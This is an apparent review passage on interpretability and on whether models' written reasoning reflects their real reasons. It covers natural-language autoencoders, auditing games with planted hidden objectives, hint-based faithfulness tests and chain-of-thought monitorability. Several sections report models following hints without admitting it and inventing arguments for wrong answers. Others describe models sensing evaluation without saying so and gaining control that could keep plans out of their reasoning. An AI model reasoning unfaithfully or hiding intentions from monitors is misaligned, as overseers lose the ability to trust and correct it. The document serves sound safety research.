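Even if a circuit passes the tests, it may not be how the model does the task, because another circuit might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for other circuits that pass in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they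 found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network, so even intervention doesn't always single out one explanation.

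The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. These were toy networks, and the circuit test required only that a circuit reproduce the behavior. A completeness test would probably have eliminated some of the 85 circuits. Still, Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks this problem disappears in larger models should have to show why.

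If the goal is to predict or control a model's output, any circuit that does so is enough. But an auditor who wants to know which of two reasons the model acted on needs more evidence than a circuit that works.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A graph takes considerable effort for every prompt, so researchers have also trained models to describe activations directly. One such model, an activation oracle, answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. Its developers can train it only on questions whose answers they already know, for example from the text the other model was reading.

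A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without labeled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and estimates the activation as ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbalizer gets a higher reward for text that lets the reconstructor estimate h more accurately. The trained NLAs' reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

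This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays in English because the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalize it for drifting from that style. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction therefore only shows that a text identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a soup recipe" whenever the model was reading about tax law. The reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn to turn "soup" into a tax-law activation, so the reconstruction could be excellent even if every description were false.

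Real NLAs are not that bad, but their descriptions do include false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that claims that recur across several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true, so they read the descriptions for themes. Such checks only compare a description with the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not count a description as false even if it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, because nobody can rule out that the description is true of the underlying computation.

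Interventions also help here. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. This had the intended effect about half the time, and the line often ended in "mouse" or "house". The description evidently reflected something that influences the rhyme.

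Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to look for cases where Claude suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. The NLA descriptions mention this suspicion more often for test transcripts than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers make a test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered that a prompt looks artificial. The evidence shows that the NLA tracks some difference between tests and real use, but it does not establish that Claude believes it is being tested.

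Two late-2026 evaluations found that more training has both benefits and drawbacks. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that longer training made descriptions of activations more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also increased the unsupported detail in them. Chen proposes having the text predict a range of possible activations instead of one, which kept the gains and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

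In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that resemble audits. The NLAs could bring out information that the model had but did not report well. Under nearly every one of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was better at judging a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. (A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the NLA had less to offer there.)

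Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and improvements to the NLA's design did not help. On some other tests, scores fell with further training even though reconstruction kept improving. Adding an extra reward for true statements only near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague.

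### Planted behaviors and natural ones

Much of the favorable evidence for these tools comes from auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and ask an auditor to find it. A tool is useful if auditors do better with it than without it. SAEs, activation oracles and NLAs have all passed this test. In one game, AI agents with an NLA identified the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behavior more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without access to the model's training data.

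A planted quirk may be unusually easy to spot, though. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves ideas in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. When a model behaves oddly without having been trained to, the cause is usually in the prompt and doesn't stand out.

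Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects such natural cases. It samples 30 responses from a model for each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real user conversations. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. An AI investigator then runs 5–15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior occurs in new responses. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1–2.

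This process produced the case of Gemma-3-27B misreading a function because its parameters were named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped everything in between. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counted as true. The false claims were also plausible, because they came from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing.

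A predictor then judged 1,294 such claims about Gemma. It saw only the transcript in one condition, and in the others it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times per claim. The scores below are the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
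|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. It also held after an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better ways to use the tools.

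The predictors did use what the tools returned. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a celebrity's name itself and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer. More generally, the NLA shifted predictions towards "no effect", which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

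The NLA descriptions rarely stated the connection between cause and effect. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but the transcript already contained both. Of the 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked, only 3 (0.6%) had an NLA description that explicitly gave the edited factor as the cause. This rose to only 1.2% when they searched every token instead of just those the predictor had chosen.

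One defense of NLAs is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues asked older Claude models to guess the four causes reported in the original NLA paper's case studies, given only a description of each behavior. Each cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are few, and a cause may be easier to guess once somebody has described the behavior well, but the result weakens the defense.

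The test may still understate what the tools can do. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits of new models deal with things like code written to fool a grader, which may have clearer representations. Auditors also tend to follow up the most surprising outputs, which may be more informative than average ones. And they often want to know what a model believed, for example whether it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. But a finding that it did is mainly reassuring if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the permission otherwise, and the tools failed to improve predictions of that kind. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive.

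The predictors could not intervene on the model, since changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore provides little evidence about circuits, which researchers test by intervening. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations contain the causal information at all, or whether only the model's weights or circuits do.

### Training a model to predict itself

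CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behavior. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including some with prompts from a different source, and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score.

The training also carried over to a task it did not include. In this task, a user gives an opinion on a moral question, the model agrees, and the researchers ask whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training. Afterwards, it did so in 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer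 and in none of the others.

These gains might come from a model's access to its own workings, or just from learning how it tends to behave. To find out, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study of the same two models found that they had an advantage in predicting themselves, on a narrower task with planted hints. The researchers are unsure why the results differ.

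## Do models' written reasoning and self-explanations give their real reasons?

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got there, it writes that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used a different method. One group of features estimated the sum's approximate size, another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two results together produced 95.

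The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many human explanations in its training text. It had to find its own method for getting sums right, and nothing in training required that method to match the explanations.

Claude wrote this self-explanation after its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be the real reasoning. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. A single pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of steps, so a long calculation may have to go through the text. Developers would then get a readable record of the reasoning without extra work, whereas an attribution graph takes hours to produce. But a model can also reach an answer in its activations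 and then write a justification that has no influence on it. The text may also influence the answer but leave out the factor that decided it.

Two studies from 2023 gave early evidence of these problems. Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checked whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks.

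### The hint test

Most later studies build on Turpin and colleagues' method. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those 200 cases, the faithfulness score is 25%. The other 800 cases don't count because the hint had no visible effect for the reasoning to mention.

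In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek's R1 scored 39%. Some of the hints were meant to be more worrying. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, was given the correct answer and had to decide whether to use it. On hints of this kind, Claude scored 41% and R1 scored 19%. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to save space.

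Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a model gets a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint that marks "fish" as correct. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

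A low score is fairly strong evidence that a model's written reasoning leaves out real reasons. The researchers know that the hint changed the answer, so anyone who relies on an explanation that omits it will be wrong about the reason. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model could always report the kinds of hints researchers plant and still leave out influences that nobody thought to test.

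### What counts as a mention

Not every reasoning model scores low. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) and those that gave somebody's opinion (53.9%).

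These numbers depend heavily on the grader. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On opinion hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If two studies report scores ten points apart, the gap may come from how they graded the answers and not from any difference between the models.

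A model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer, as in "The professor suggests A, but let me check". In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) counted mentions of the hint by searching for words such as "professor" and "metadata". Young searched the model's thinking text and final answer separately in 10,506 cases where the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

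| Thinking text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 11.8% |

The hint was missing from the final answer in about 67% of these cases and from the thinking text in about 12%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the top scorer in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer 92.5% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used none of the search words in 819 final answers.

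The word search probably overstates how often the thinking text acknowledges the hint. It counts ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which could easily appear in several thousand tokens whether or not the hint mattered. On some of the questions, the model might also have made the same mistake without a hint. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between thinking and answer, because the gap is large, but readers can't tell from the table how often the thinking text gives the real reason.

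### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. Noticing a professor's opinion and going along with it takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when the hint test counts it as unfaithful. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model has to put at least some of them in the text. Breaking into a well-defended computer system is more likely to require written steps than agreeing with a professor, and it matters more for safety.

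The reply shifts the question from faithfulness to monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. This is a lower standard, because a text can leave out much and still reveal a plan to cheat. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that see the reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only the actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. In Anthropic's hint test, however, longer chains were less faithful, perhaps because the model didn't need the extra text to reach its answer.

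It is hard to tell whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For Claude Opus on medical questions, the answer changed less than 2% of the time, and they call such reasoning decorative. But Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of school mathematics problems right with written reasoning and 2% without it, even though deleting any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. Kimi's accuracy clearly depends on writing something, so a small effect from a single deletion may just mean that the text is redundant or that the model can fill in the missing step.

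At the other extreme, when OpenAI's o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed 88% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty regard this as genuine step-by-step reasoning and attribute it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. But when they gave o4-mini only one sentence of its reasoning, it reached its original answer in 1.6% of cases, whereas guessing between two options should do so about half the time. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer, in which case the 88% figure is weak evidence about how it reasons.

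METR's argument also depends on what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and this is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well a model reasons with no chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one (controllability).

Reasoning without text improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the first and largest stage of training aims only to reduce it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence for this relationship and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress will let models do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and METR's argument will apply to fewer tasks.

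Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. A looped transformer, for example, runs activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built this way. OpenAI's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in the model's monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar trend in tests of unreleased models, with several properties that make systems monitorable weakening.

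OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. A model with more control over its reasoning text would be better able to keep a plan out of it, if it had one. This doesn't show that models use that ability to deceive anyone. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had already warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

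### What training does to the reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the chain of thought contains. This makes reasoning that leads to correct answers more common. Disclosing the use of a hint doesn't help the model get the answer right, so there is little reason to expect this training to encourage it.

Anthropic hoped that training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems would teach it to rely more on its chain of thought, and that it would then mention hints more often. At first it did, with relative gains of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The scores then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

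Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, argues that this kind of training can improve monitorability as a side effect. Both results can be right because faithfulness and monitorability are different measures, but the plateau Anthropic found suggests that rewarding correct answers is not enough by itself. Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, such as a statement that it will cheat, can make the reasoning less informative.

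Another option is to reward the model for reasoning that helps someone predict its behavior. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with a second model, the simulator. The main model answers a question that contains a hint. The simulator reads its reasoning and predicts what the main model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the main model rewrites its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it, trying up to ten times to get a correct prediction from the simulator. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The model can still follow hints, as long as its reasoning shows that it does.

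Rewarding a model only for mentioning the hint would teach it to blame the hint every time, so Hase and Potts use a score that also penalizes blaming the hint when it made no difference. In the invented example above, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the 200 cases where the hint mattered. Suppose the reasoning also blamed the hint in 40 of the 800 cases where the hint made no difference, and so correctly avoided blaming it in the other 95%. The score is the geometric mean of the two rates, √(0.25 × 0.95), or about 49%, and would be zero for a model that always blamed the hint.

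The method raised this score by 35 points. Simply describing the test to the model, or asking it to reason for longer, worked less well. But the improvement didn't extend to hints against an answer, such as a professor's opinion that A is wrong. Hase and Potts also tried the method on general questions, where the simulator has to predict the model's answer to a related question. The related question might ask for the least of something instead of the most, or ask about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On these questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

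The difference makes sense because a model can learn to look for planted hints and report them, while an explanation that lets somebody predict its answer to a new question has to convey the relevant knowledge and how the model applies it. The test on general questions was also demanding, because Hase and Potts chose questions on which the simulator would have expected a different answer. Still, an auditor who doesn't know in advance what influenced a model faces a situation more like the general questions, so the 2-point gain is probably the better guide to how much the method would help.

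Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs neither planted hints nor a monitor. (Usman Anwar also led the 2024 paper that listed the 18 challenges.) It rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y, in the sense of mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training. In ordinary models it made unsafe responses easier to predict. However, a text can be informative about an answer and still give the wrong reason for it. The long false argument for "fish" would let any reader predict that the model is about to choose fish.

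Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as a kind of consistency between a model's account of its behavior and what it does across many inputs. Developers can achieve this consistency by changing either the account or the behavior. If a model writes that it ignored the professor but in fact followed him, they can train it to say that it followed him or to actually ignore him. Hase and Potts changed the account, as did the self-prediction training with CHIVE's experiments. Changing the behavior may be better when people want the model to act on the reason it states.

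### Programs and proofs

When a task can be specified formally, writing the steps as a program ties them more closely to the answer. In Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young summarizes, a model translates a question into code, such as Python, and ordinary software runs the code to get the answer.

When a model writes a program to make decisions, the code shows how the program decides but not why the model wrote it that way. Suppose a bank's model writes a program that rejects every applicant who earns less than $30,000. An auditor can confirm from the code that postcodes play no part in the decisions, but can't tell from it why the model chose $30,000. The model might have taken the number from a hint in its prompt.

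The same is true of machine-checked proofs. Suppose a model fixes a bug in a software library and then writes a proof that the repaired library cannot crash with a memory error. A proof checker verifies every step mechanically, so users can rely on the result without trusting the model or understanding how it found the proof. The proof guarantees only the property as stated, and people still have to judge whether that is the property they need. A valid proof also doesn't show why the model fixed the bug one way rather than another.
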